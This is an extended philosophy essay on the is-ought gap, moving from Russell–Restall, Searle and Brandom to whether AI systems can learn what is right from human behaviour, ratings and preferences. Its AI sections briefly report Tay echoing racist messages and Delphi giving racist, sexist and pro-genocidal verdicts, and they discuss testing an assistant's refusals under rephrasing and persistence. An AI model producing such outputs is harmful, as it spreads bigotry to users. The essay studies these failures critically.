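Russell had worked out a different repair with Greg Restall. *Barriers to Implication* (Russell and Restall, 2010) treats the is-ought gap as one of several similar principles. For example, nobody can deduce what will happen tomorrow from what has happened so far, or that every patient on a ward has measles from facts about particular patients. Prior's trick works against these principles too. If the man in bed four has a fever, it follows that he has a fever or every patient on the ward has measles. Since few people would give up the principle about patients because of that argument, it seems reasonable to look for a restatement that protects all of these principles.

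The restatement uses the kind of model logicians use to interpret "ought". A model contains a set of possible worlds, one of which counts as the actual world. Some of the worlds count as "superb", in Russell's later term, because everyone in them does what they ought to do. "The nurse ought to keep silent" is true in a model if she keeps silent in all the superb worlds, and "The nurse may keep silent" is true if she keeps silent in at least one. To change only the norms of a model, one chooses a different set of superb worlds and leaves everything else unchanged.

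*A sentence is preserved if, whenever it is true in a model, it stays true under every change of norms.*
*A sentence is fragile if, whenever it is true in a model, some change of norms makes it false.*

"The nurse said 'I promise'" is preserved, because choosing different superb worlds does not alter what she said. "The nurse ought to keep silent" is fragile, provided that every model contains a world where she talks. One can then make that world the only superb one, and the sentence becomes false. (Russell and Restall also allowed changes that add new worlds, which takes care of models where she never talks.)

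The theorem is that preserved premises never entail a fragile conclusion, as long as the premises can all be true together. The proof takes four steps:

*1. Since the premises can all be true together, they are all true in some model M.*
*2. If the conclusion is false in M, the premises do not entail it.*
*3. If the conclusion is true in M, some change of norms produces a model N where it is false, because it is fragile.*
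*4. The premises are still true in N, because they are preserved. So they do not entail the conclusion in this case either.*

The proof holds however many facts are added, because a collection of preserved sentences is itself preserved, whether it describes one nurse's career or everything people have ever written about promises.

Prior's "or" sentence is neither preserved nor fragile. In a model where tea-drinking is not common in England and all New Zealanders ought to be shot, the sentence is true, but a change of norms makes it false, so it is not preserved. In a model where tea-drinking is common, the sentence is true whatever the norms are, so it is not fragile. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to Tea-Drinker 1, which has the sentence as its conclusion, or to Tea-Drinker 2, which has it as a premise. Prior's dilemma assumed that every sentence is either descriptive or normative,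 but under these definitions some sentences are neither.

Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objected that too many sentences count as neither descriptive nor normative. "Every citizen ought to vote" is plainly a moral claim, but it is not fragile, because in a model without citizens it is true whatever the norms are. The same goes for "Every nurse who has promised silence ought to keep silent". This omission is serious, because someone would need a bridge premise like that to get from the nurse's words to her duty. The theorem leaves open whether facts entail such premises, so it does little to rule out deriving an "ought" from an "is".

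Vranas also found a counterexample. If something happens in every possible world, it happens in every superb world, so "This is necessary" entails "This is obligatory". The premise is preserved, and the conclusion is normative by the 2010 definition because adding worlds can make it false. These models' definition of "ought" also implies that two and two ought to make four, which sounds odd and which some logicians deny.

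### A theorem with an exception

Russell's later version, which she defends at length in *Barriers to Entailment* (2023), classifies more sentences as normative. A sentence is *breakable* if there is at least one model where it is true and where some change of norms would make it false. Every sentence is now either preserved or breakable. Prior's "or" sentence is breakable, and so is the claim about nurses who have promised silence. The new theorem contains an exception:

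*Preserved premises never entail a breakable conclusion, unless the conclusion stays true under every change of norms in every model where the premises are true.*

Tea-Drinker 1 falls under the exception, because once tea-drinking is common in England, the "or" sentence is true whatever anyone ought to do. Tea-Drinker 2 does not need the exception, because its premises are not preserved when norms change. In a model where tea-drinking is uncommon and New Zealanders ought to be shot, a change of norms makes one of the premises false.

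The exception also covers a more interesting argument, which George Mavrodes published in 1964. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, the fact that a nurse cannot be at two bedsides at once implies that it is not the case that she ought to be. People on a ward might actually reason this way. But no choice of superb worlds could include one where she does the impossible, so the conclusion holds under any norms.

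The exception covers every valid argument from preserved premises. If the premises of such an argument are true in a model, they remain true when we change the model's norms, and the conclusion must then be true as well because the argument is valid. We therefore cannot use the theorem to show in advance that a proposed derivation will fail. Russell expected some critics to call the theorem trivial. Humberstone quotes her reply that Hume's Law was never "an esoteric mathematical view" and that it counts in the theorem's favour that people can easily grasp it.

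The theorem does at least show that a conclusion validly derived from pure description must hold under every system of norms, including one that requires nurses to read patients' records aloud in public. Such a conclusion cannot help a nurse decide which norms to follow.

Daniel Singer's *Mind the Is-Ought Gap* (2015) argues, roughly, that no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a *relevantly* normative conclusion, meaning one whose truth still depends on the norms once we assume the premises. We can show why by using Gibbard's pairs of worlds and norms. Suppose the premises are true in world w whatever the norms are, while the conclusion is false in w under norms n. Then the premises are true and the conclusion is false at the pair (w, n), so the argument is invalid.

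On this formulation, the conclusion of Tea-Drinker 1 is not relevantly normative, because its truth no longer depends on the norms once we assume that tea-drinking is common. The formulation also gives a sensible result for the bridge premise about nurses, which follows from the fact that no nurse has ever promised silence, but only because it then applies to nobody. If the premises leave it possible that a nurse has promised silence, the bridge premise depends on the norms and no longer follows.

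Toomas Karmo made a related proposal in 1988, that a sentence may be ethical in one possible world and not in another. According to Humberstone, Russell resists this because she thinks that whether a sentence is normative depends on its meaning, which doesn't vary between possible worlds. Singer's thesis need not conflict with that, since it can concern only whether the norms still matter to the truth of Prior's "or" sentence, given certain premises, while the sentence's meaning stays the same.

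### Searle's derivation from a promise

In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, the American philosopher John Searle (1964) offered a derivation that looks much more like ordinary moral reasoning than Prior's arguments, which would not change anyone's behaviour. The derivation starts from the fact that Jones said certain words to Smith and ends with a conclusion about what Jones ought to do.

| Searle's line | What he adds in order to reach it |
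|---|---|
| 1. Jones said, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." | Nothing, because this is the starting point. |
| 2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars. | Anyone who says these words under certain conditions makes a promise, and those conditions obtained. For example, Jones was serious and was not acting in a play. |
| 3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay. | To promise something is to place oneself under an obligation to do it. |
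| 4. Jones is under an obligation to pay. | Other things being equal, people who have placed themselves under an obligation are under one, and other things are equal. |
| 5. Jones ought to pay. | Other things being equal, people ought to do what they are under an obligation to do, and other things are equal. |

Searle regarded the additions as facts about English usage, facts about the situation, or claims that are true because of what "promise" and "obligation" mean. He denied that any of them was a moral principle. He considered it an *institutional fact* that Jones promised, meaning a fact that can exist only because of an institution with rules, just as nobody could score a run without the rules of baseball.

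The assumption that other things are equal may hide a value judgment. Teo Grünberg notes that Searle himself recognised that deciding whether other things are equal often involves evaluation. When the nurse's patient is about to infect his wife, nobody can say whether other things are equal without deciding how much the wife's safety matters. One could avoid this judgment by weakening the conclusion to "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay", which is still an "ought" statement.

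The claims that link the steps in Searle's derivation are more troublesome. *Jak ‘powinien’ może wynikać z ‘jest’?* ("How can 'ought' follow from 'is'?") raises the suspicion that the derivation is circular, because it regards at least one of these claims as undoubtedly normative, namely that people ought to do what they have bound themselves to do. If it is, Searle has supplied a normative bridge premise, even if the claim is true by definition.

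If the facts stay the same but the norms change so that nobody ought to do what he has promised, line 1 is still true, since Jones still said the words, but line 5 is false. Searle would answer that these norms make no sense, because a person who thinks promises bind nobody doesn't understand what a promise is. If he is right, logicians should leave out models with such norms, and then line 5 does follow from Jones's words together with the facts about the situation. Russell's theorem would still hold, since she points out that a different choice of models also changes which sentences count as normative. The theorem therefore cannot refute Searle. The disagreement is about whether a person can fully understand the word "promise" and still deny that promises bind.

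There is some reason to think that a person can recognize what an institution requires of her without accepting that she ought to do it. Suppose nurses who conceal medication errors invent an institution called pledging. Anyone who signs the rota makes a pledge, which by definition places her under an obligation to hide colleagues' mistakes. If a new nurse signs, Searle's argument goes through with "pledge" in place of "promise", and it concludes that she ought to hide an overdose from the patient. But the staff cannot make it right to hide an overdose by defining a word. The derivation shows only what pledging requires of her. She can admit this and still refuse to use the word, just as the critic in Dummett's example refuses to use the slur "Boche".

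Searle considered a similar objection. An anthropologist could go through the same five lines and mean only that Jones did what these people call promising, and that according to them he ought to pay, so that every line would report what people think. Searle replied that this is a different argument and does not show that his own is invalid when its lines are taken literally. He is right, but a speaker who takes the lines literally has accepted the institution of promising, and that acceptance is not among the facts reported in line 1. Someone who accepts the institution can derive line 5. The new nurse has not yet decided whether to accept the institution of pledging, and the derivation cannot be used to settle that question for her.

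Smith relies on Jones's promise, which Jones was free not to make, whereas the pledge harms patients who had no say in it. These differences are good reasons to accept the institution of promising and reject that of pledging, but Searle's derivation does not depend on them.

### How Brandom would read the same lines

Brandom could accept nearly all of these steps and still disagree with Searle about what they establish. Brandom thinks the norms enter between lines 1 and 2, when Smith goes from reporting the sounds Jones made to taking him to have promised.

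Smith also doesn't need Searle's linking claims as premises, since they only put into words an inference he already accepts in practice. He doesn't have to establish that other things are equal before concluding that Jones is bound, because for Brandom an inference can be good even if further information would make it a bad one.

So Brandom would reject the demand for a bridge premise, which readers of Hume usually make when someone moves from "promised" to "ought". But he would not claim to have derived a norm from facts that contain none. A scorekeeper who infers that Jones is bound *endorses* the inference, and another scorekeeper may challenge it. This fits the new nurse's situation, since her colleagues think signing the rota binds her and she can ask them why it should. Line 5 also ends with Brandom's "should", so Jones could accept it without ever concluding "I shall pay".

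### Logic, identity and justification

Dispositionalism could be true even if Searle's critics are right that no description of the ward entails that the nurse is bound. The logical gap concerns which sentences follow from which, not whether two sentences describe the same fact. For example, nobody can deduce a claim about hedgehogs from premises that do not mention them, except in the vacuous way Pigden described, yet hedgehogs are natural animals made of cells.

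The models in Russell's proof help explain why. A model only has to respect the meanings of the logical words. Logic alone does not connect "water" with "H₂O", so a logician can construct a model where a glass contains water but no H₂O. This is no evidence that water isn't H₂O. Similarly, a logician can hold all the facts about the ward fixed and change the norms. If the nurse's obligation consists in a certain pattern of tendencies among the people around her, then no real ward could have that pattern while she was free to talk. The model would describe something impossible, but it would still be logically valid as a model.

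To infer from a description of those tendencies that the nurse is bound, the dispositionalist has to add the premise that being bound consists in having them. Pigden argued in 1989 that such a premise can properly be called moral. A reduction can therefore succeed without violating the logical gap between "is" and "ought". Supervenience is also compatible with the gap. Pigden points out that even if the natural facts make it necessary that the nurse ought to keep silent, the claim connecting those facts to the obligation is not a truth of logic.

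The proof does not support expressivism either, though expressivists need its result. Pigden observes that essentially the same reasoning shows that claims about the past do not entail substantive claims about the future. Nobody would conclude from this that weather forecasts express attitudes instead of describing the weather. Expressivists have to show in some other way that moral claims do not describe, such as by Gibbard's account of what it is to accept a norm. Likewise, refuting dispositionalism requires an objection to the reduction itself, and the best candidates are still the examples of the gossiping nurse and Smith's forgotten carrying.

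Successfully reducing moral commitments to dispositions would not close the gap in justification. If the staff who conceal errors learned that their commitment consists in their reproaches and their reliance on one another, they would know how to end it, but not whether they should. Conversely, a nurse needs no theory of what obligations consist in to justify her silence to the patient's sister. She can explain that the patient asked for it and would be hurt if she talked.

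Someone might object that this holds only for a reduction of commitment, and that a reduction of *rightness* would justify norms directly. If Railton is correct that being right is the same as serving everyone's interests, weighted equally, then showing that a rule serves them in this way shows that it is right. It would be odd to accept both this identity and the facts about interests and still ask whether the rule was right. But a nurse who doubts that patients' interests should count as much as the hospital's will not accept the identity. To persuade her, Railton would have to argue that equal weight is the right standard, and that argument is the justification she was asking for.

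## Whether a machine can learn what is right from what people do

A developer who trains a ward assistant on human behaviour starts from facts, such as which requests nurses refused and which answers people preferred, and hopes the assistant will do what it ought to do. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that this often amounts to deriving an "ought" from an "is". They think the word "values" makes the step easy to miss. Someone's values may be her preferences, which others can discover by watching or asking her. But the word can also mean ethical principles that one can defend with reasons, and watching people does not show whether their preferences are defensible.

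Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from the people who wrote to it on Twitter. When some of them sent racist and misogynistic messages, Tay replied with similar ones, and Microsoft immediately ended the experiment. Tay's failure was obvious, but if an assistant learned from the notes of nurses who conceal medication errors, it would leave overdoses out of its own notes, and nobody on that ward would think anything had gone wrong.

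### The premise that machines ought to have our values

A developer could make the reasoning valid by adding a bridge premise, such as "Machines ought to have our values". Kim and colleagues accept this because they adopt Singer's version of the is-ought gap, which allows arguments with a normative premise. But they point out that one can ask what justifies the added premise. If the answer is only another fact about people, the argument again infers an "ought" from an "is".

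In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) argued that it is self-defeating to assume a machine can learn what is right from what people do, because people do not want to have all the values they observe in one another. A nurse who has watched her colleagues cut corners doesn't usually wish to be more like them, and a machine that copied them would not have the values she wants it to have.

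Training a machine only on good behaviour requires someone to decide first which behaviour is good. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They suggest that on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle people instead. Whoever picks well-behaved pedestrians for it to watch is applying an ethical standard that did not come from the pedestrians.

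Other researchers have trained systems on the judgments of professional ethicists. Kim and colleagues object that we cannot tell whether ethicists' intuitions tend to be right until we have identified valid principles in some other way, and that we could then use those principles directly. This objection is slightly too strong, because we can sometimes tell that experts are reliable without knowing what they know. A patient can have good reason to trust a pharmacist about doses, for example, because he can see whether people recover. But ethics has no equally plain test of success, and experiments have found that irrelevant factors sway professional ethicists about as much as other people.

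### Using data to apply a principle

Kim and colleagues propose taking principles from ethical theory and using data only to apply them. One of their principles, the generalization principle, concerns *action plans*, which state what an agent will do and for what reasons. Under this principle, a plan is ethical only if the agent can rationally believe that her reasons would still apply if everyone who had those reasons acted on them.

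Suppose an ambulance driver plans to use her siren and lights whenever they would get her there sooner, even if she is only collecting someone for a routine appointment. Let C(a) mean that driver a can arrive sooner by using them, and let A(a) mean that she uses them. Her plan is C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a), where the arrow means that she takes C(a) to justify A(a). The principle then yields a *test proposition*, which has to be true if the plan is to be ethical:

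*◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )*

Here P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ₐ means "driver a can rationally believe that", and ∀x means "for every driver x". So the driver must be able to rationally believe that all ambulance drivers could follow the same plan while her own siren still got her there sooner. If motorists would start to ignore sirens they heard all day, the proposition is false and the plan is unethical. A developer can find out what motorists would do by asking them or training a model to predict it. Whether motorists *approve* of the plan doesn't matter, because the principle already determines what would make it wrong.

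This keeps the "is" and the "ought" apart, but the test is less definite than the notation suggests. It is physically possible, though unlikely, that motorists would keep giving way. In another example, Kim and colleagues allow a driver to brake sharply in front of a closely following car because the second car could possibly avoid a collision, "even if this is improbable". If improbable outcomes count in that case, it is hard to see why they shouldn't count for the siren, and then very few plans would fail the test. Someone has to decide how likely an outcome must be to count, and they can't settle that by surveying motorists.

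The principles also need a justification. Kim and colleagues say they are not trying to defend them in the paper, but they sketch an argument from the universality of reason. If someone thinks certain reasons justify her action, she must accept that they would justify the same action by anyone else to whom they applied. The staff who conceal medication errors could accept this and be happy for every hospital to do the same. Their plan would pass the test if patients everywhere remained trusting, but fail if patients began to demand independent checks.

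Kim and colleagues would need their principle of autonomy to condemn concealment in either case. The principle forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent. The patient plans to get treatment for whatever is harming him, and concealment interferes with that. They argue that anyone who violates another person's autonomy contradicts herself, because that person might have the same reasons to interfere with her, and she would then be endorsing interference with her own plans. But a chess player can admit that her opponent has just as good a reason to stop her from winning without wanting to lose. The argument therefore doesn't tell the nurse why patients should have equal standing, and neither did Habermas's. Kim and colleagues do replace "Machines ought to have our values" with premises that philosophers have at least tried to defend.

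### Inferring what people want from what they do

A developer might settle for a machine that learns what people want and leaves open whether they ought to want it. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a system observes someone's behaviour and tries to work out her *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much she wants it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone does not determine the reward function.

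They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner is whatever turns a person's wants into actions, and it includes her skill, her biases and her lapses. The result is her *policy* π, which lists what she would do in every situation and so is roughly a complete list of her dispositions. The theorem is:

*For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.*

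The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that produces π whatever the rewards are. A less trivial result concerns reversed signs. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then:

*−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)*

If a planner and a reward function fit someone's behaviour, the same pair with both signs reversed fits it equally well. For example, a perfect maximiser of a reward function R behaves exactly like a perfect minimiser of −R.

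The nurse refuses to tell a journalist about her patient but tells her friend on Fridays. In each situation she can stay silent or tell, and the option she wants has a reward of +1 and the other −1. The table lists five explanations that fit everything she does, and what an assistant would do if it adopted the wants in each explanation.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What the assistant would do |
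|---|---|---|
| Silence with both | She takes the better option, except with her friend on Fridays. | Refuse both |
| Silence with the journalist, telling with the friend | She always takes the better option. | Refuse the journalist and tell the friend |
| Telling with the journalist, silence with the friend | She always takes the worse option. | Tell the journalist and refuse the friend |
| Telling with both | She takes the worse option, except with her friend on Fridays. | Tell both |
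| Nothing (every reward is 0) | She refuses the journalist and tells the friend, whatever the rewards are. | Either, since neither matters |

Watching her for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her whole policy. When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest, so one might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one here too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

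A program can produce the explanation on which the nurse always takes the better option by rewarding whatever she does, so it needs to be hardly any longer than a program that describes her behaviour. No explanation that fits can be much shorter, because applying the planner to the rewards recovers the behaviour. The explanation on which she never makes a mistake is therefore always among the simplest. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the rewards also adds almost nothing to a program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a nurse who wants silence and sometimes lapses from one who wants to tell everybody and nearly always fails.

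Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable account of a human being is far from the simplest, because it has to specify the person's errors in detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. An account of what they wanted would have to state how strong this effect was, and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about complexity is a conjecture, but the result about reversed signs does not depend on it. Both proofs about simplicity assume an ordinary programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation was the shortest, but they would first have to know which explanation was right.

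We assume that people mostly do what they want, and that weakness is more likely with a friend over dinner than with a stranger on the phone, so nobody seriously believes that the nurse is trying to tell the journalist and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Their theorem also applies to human observers, so they conclude that people who agree about what others want must share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

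They describe the result as an instance of Hume's problem. That comparison needs care, because what the nurse wants is a fact about her psychology, not yet a claim about what she ought to do. The closer parallel is with Smith, who forgets to carry when adding. In both cases the dispositions fit several accounts, and choosing between them requires deciding which responses are mistakes.

Looking inside the person might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker with a very strong hand while Bob plays as though his were even stronger. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, one could inspect it to see whether it calculated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But one would have to know what the program's variables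 stood for, and nobody has labelled the variables in a brain.

Even if a developer solved all this and knew exactly what everyone wanted, the staff on the concealing ward would still want to hide their errors, and Kim and colleagues could still ask why a machine should help them. Lewis would look instead to what the staff would want to want if they fully imagined the consequences. But they may never have imagined them fully, so their behaviour is even weaker evidence of what they would want to want than of what they want now.

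### The Delphi experiment

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a system that had learned moral judgments directly from people's opinions. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, mostly from paid online workers (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). A user typed in a phrase and Delphi returned a short verdict. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

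*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, reports that Delphi matched the workers' labels on 92.8% of the examples held back from training. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, matched 60.2%, and the later GPT-4 matched 79.5%. Delphi's higher score does not show that it knew more about ethics, because it had trained on other judgments from the same collection and "correct" meant agreeing with workers who were mostly white, educated and American.

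Members of the public soon got verdicts from Delphi that almost nobody would defend. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi's answer was that it is okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, but not $15 billion. Visitors could also get racist, sexist and even pro-genocidal answers from it, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Delphi also had trouble with unlawful acts. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes Delphi's developers as saying that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. That "should" expresses a norm of their own, which they did not need a survey to know.

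Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argued that the whole approach was confused. Training of this kind makes a system more likely to output the judgment people recorded for a situation, so at best it reproduces what a poll of the same people would have found. Some of the judgments were not moral ones, such as Delphi's judgment that it is bad to drink soy milk if one is allergic to soy. Jiang and colleagues had presented Delphi as a model of *descriptive* ethics, the study of what people think is right, but Talat and colleagues replied that a system that outputs moral verdicts is prescribing, whatever its developers intended.

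This criticism applies to "It's wrong" but not to "Most of the people we asked would call it wrong". Expressivists draw the same distinction between endorsing a norm and ascribing one to somebody. Delphi gave verdicts of the first kind, though a label could have turned each one into a report of what people would say. The journal version more carefully describes Delphi as predicting the judgments of American participants, which its developers do not necessarily endorse. But a user who asks whether to tell her patient about an overdose wants to know what she should do, not what most people would say.

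Talat and colleagues also saw a conflict between collecting diverse opinions and returning one answer. A system that gives a single verdict has to suppress the disagreement that a survey would report. They added that moral views develop through argument and dissent, which an average leaves out. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, a system like Delphi would have treated abolitionists' views as noise.

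Jiang and colleagues' decision to start from opinions drew on a 1951 proposal by the American philosopher John Rawls to collect people's judgments about particular cases and look for the patterns behind them. Rawls later held that principles of justice should sometimes overrule widely shared judgments, and that judgments about cases should sometimes change the principles, a method he called reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues agree that a machine would need both, and regard Delphi as only half of the procedure. They also hoped that learning from many people would reduce the influence of their own values. That aim is understandable, but it also relies on a value judgment, that the machine should be guided more by the crowd's opinions than by the researchers'.

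### Ratings and written rules

Today's developers mostly apply ratings and written rules to the assistant itself, instead of building a separate judge of morality. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe human feedback as the standard way of trying to make such systems behave morally. The argument implicit in it runs roughly as follows:

*Raters preferred answer A to answer B.*
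*The assistant ought to give the answers that raters prefer.*
*So the assistant ought to give answer A and not answer B.*

The second line is the bridge premise. There is a further assumption in the way developers usually turn comparisons into numbers. They suppose that a rater is more likely to choose an answer the better she thinks it is:

*Probability of choosing A over B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))*

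Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. If raters choose A three times out of four, r(A) is higher than r(B) by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If we assumed instead that raters choose the *worse* answer just as regularly, the same ratings would make r(A) lower by 1.1. Nobody assumes this, but the ratings do not rule it out, so the formula is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The formula also allows only for random mistakes. If a confident tone reliably impresses raters, the method treats confidence as something they want rather than something that misleads them.

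The bridge premise is easy to see when the rules are written down. The hospital's rule that the assistant must not disclose records is already a norm, so it doesn't have to be inferred from behaviour. The premise that the assistant ought to follow the hospital's rules still needs defending, and the natural defence is that the hospital is responsible for the records. That defence would not help if managers on the concealing ward wrote a rule against mentioning errors.

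Applying the rule still depends on facts about what people do. The people or models that grade an assistant's answers have to decide whether telling a physiotherapist about next week's patient counts as disclosure. A model grader learned how to use the word "disclose" from human writing. Developers therefore also rely on the premise that what the graders count as disclosure really is disclosure.

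### What would make a reward a moral one

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and learns a policy that maximises its total reward. Knoks and Slavkovik ask what it could mean to call such a system's behaviour moral. They draw on metanormative theory, which studies norms in general, including those of prudence and law. The theory distinguishes right from wrong, good from bad, fitting from unfitting responses, and reasons for an action from reasons against it. Rewards come in degrees, so they might represent goodness or perhaps the strength of a reason, but an action is simply right or wrong. They suggest that an action is morally right if it belongs to a policy that earns the most *moral* reward, which requires a reward function kept separate from the system's other goals.

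Knoks and Slavkovik criticise existing designs, including a system that researchers trained to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. Avoiding ghosts was supposed to stand for ethical behaviour. The system learned the restriction from demonstrations, but the rewards it inferred mixed the game's points with the penalty for eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that the system contained no moral standard by which to call anything it did moral.

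Another design gives each of several values its own reward function and ranks the values in a fixed order. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this design because it allows for different kinds of moral reason, but they object that a reason's importance varies with the circumstances. If safety always ranks above confidentiality, the nurse must reveal her patient's diagnosis to spare a visitor the slightest risk of a cold, but if confidentiality always ranks higher, she must not warn the patient's wife about a dangerous infection.

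Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss "Cake or Death", an early example in which a system does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. It can ask first, and in the state where the answer is "kill", killing three people earns a reward of 3. By their own analysis, killing is then the morally right thing to do. They rightly call the example's moral theory very odd, but their framework does not exclude it. The framework shows that the bridge premise is the claim that a given reward function represents what is morally good, and this claim has to be defended by ethical argument.

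### Whether the premise can be defended

Kim and colleagues (2018) make a good case against the premise that machines ought to copy everything people value, but their case does not rule out every bridge premise. A hospital might hold that its AI assistant ought to give the answers patients and staff would approve after hearing one another's reasons. It could argue that the people most affected usually know best what would hurt them, and that hearing one another's reasons lets them correct each other. Anyone who disputed this would be disputing a moral claim on its merits, which is what Kim and colleagues asked for.

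A different defence relies on the authority of a vote. If patients and staff vote on visiting hours, the result may bind everybody even if the losers were right about which hours were best. Kim and colleagues consider a proposal like this for driverless cars. It gives each option points according to how people rank it, and treats the option with the most points as the right one. They reply that voting may be the best way to make political decisions but is a poor guide to morality, and mention that in 1838 a convention in Pennsylvania voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote.

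That example counts against treating a majority as proof of what is right. It counts much less against the idea that a fair vote can have authority, because the men who lost their rights had no fair say in the decision. Lafont distinguishes just norms from legitimate ones, so a norm might be legitimate enough for an assistant to follow while people still argue about whether it is just. But present training data probably lack this authority. The workers who judged whether it was wrong to kill a bear were paid for their opinions, and nobody had appointed them to decide anything for hospital patients.

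One might also object that children learn morality from what other people do and say, and nobody accuses them of a fallacy. A student nurse copies the older nurses, is scolded when she chats about a patient in the lift, and in time becomes discreet. Kim and colleagues (2019) answer this by separating how someone learns a norm from what justifies it. Rewarding good behaviour is a sensible way to teach, but the fact that a learner was rewarded does not justify the norm.

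This seems right, and it applies to both kinds of learner. The student's discretion is no worse for having begun as imitation, so learning by imitation is not a decisive objection to a machine either. But she can also come to understand that patients would stop confiding in nurses who gossiped, and she can use that reason to criticise the older nurses when they gossip. Human writing contains many such reasons, and a language model trains on them along with the gossip. However, their presence in writing is just another fact about people, and a learner still has to tell the good reasons from the bad.

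### What each view would accept as a solution

For a dispositionalist, a machine that acquired the nurse's tendencies would have acquired her commitment. The difficulty is deciding which of her tendencies are mistakes, so that the machine does not also learn to talk on Fridays. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that more observation will not settle this. Lewis could accept a system that reliably predicted what people would want to want after imagining everything vividly. He would not need to defend a separate bridge premise, because on his theory a value is whatever people would want to want under those conditions.

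Brandom would be unimpressed by a score of 92.8%, since a system could match people's verdicts without grasping what follows from them. He would want it to draw and withdraw conclusions about Dr Lind as the ward sister did. Habermas would point out that workers who fill in forms alone have not taken part in a discussion. He could accept a machine that applied a rule that patients and staff had agreed on in a fair discussion, but he would not accept a prediction of their agreement as a substitute for the discussion.

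Railton could treat behaviour and complaints as evidence about people's interests. On his view, a system would learn what is right if it learned what helps and harms everyone affected and weighed each person's interests equally, even where this contradicted popular opinion. Non-naturalists could also accept that a machine could learn what is right from human judgments, much as a pupil can learn arithmetic from a teacher who is usually right. They would first have to answer Street, because if evolution has distorted our moral judgments, a machine trained on them will probably inherit the distortion.

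For expressivists, knowing which norms people accept does not settle which ones to accept. A developer who trains an assistant to follow the majority's norms has made that choice for it. Other people can dispute her choice, and may be right to, even if she has made no mistake about the data.

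## What tests of language models show about their moral dispositions

If commitments are dispositions, experiments can show whether a language model has moral commitments. The results matter even if commitments are something else, because a hospital that uses a model as an assistant still needs to know how the model will behave.

One refusal is poor evidence of a disposition to refuse. The assistant's answers should stay the same when only the wording changes, such as when a journalist asks for a patient's "notes" instead of the patient's "record", or asks in French. Its conduct should match its statements, so an assistant that calls confidentiality essential should not copy a diagnosis into an email to canteen staff. It should keep refusing when the journalist insists, or returns to the subject after an hour of harmless conversation. It should also refuse in unfamiliar cases, such as a request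 for a table of anonymous statistics from which an outsider could work out the patient's diagnosis.

Sometimes the assistant's answer ought to change from one request to the next. If the consultant puts Dr Lind back on the case, for example, the assistant should stop refusing him the record. A tester therefore has to decide beforehand which differences between two requests matter, and that is partly a moral decision.

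The number of trials matters too, because developers usually set a model to generate its words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. If an assistant refused all of 1,000 improper requests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, a hospital system that received 100,000 such requests would have about 300 disclosures. This estimate assumes that the test requests resembled the real ones.

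### Choices that fit together

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' preferences are coherent. The researchers used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question paired two outcomes and told the model to reply only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the outcomes. They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, which their developers have since superseded.

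Preferences are incoherent if they form a cycle, for example when a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that chose by tossing a coin would have cyclic preferences in a quarter of all sets of three options. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

The researchers then looked for a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number according to how strongly the model prefers it. They allowed for some inconsistency by giving each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then:

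*P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )*

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Larger models made choices that fitted this formula better, and their utilities for gambles came closer to the average utility of the possible results, as decision theorists would expect of a rational agent.

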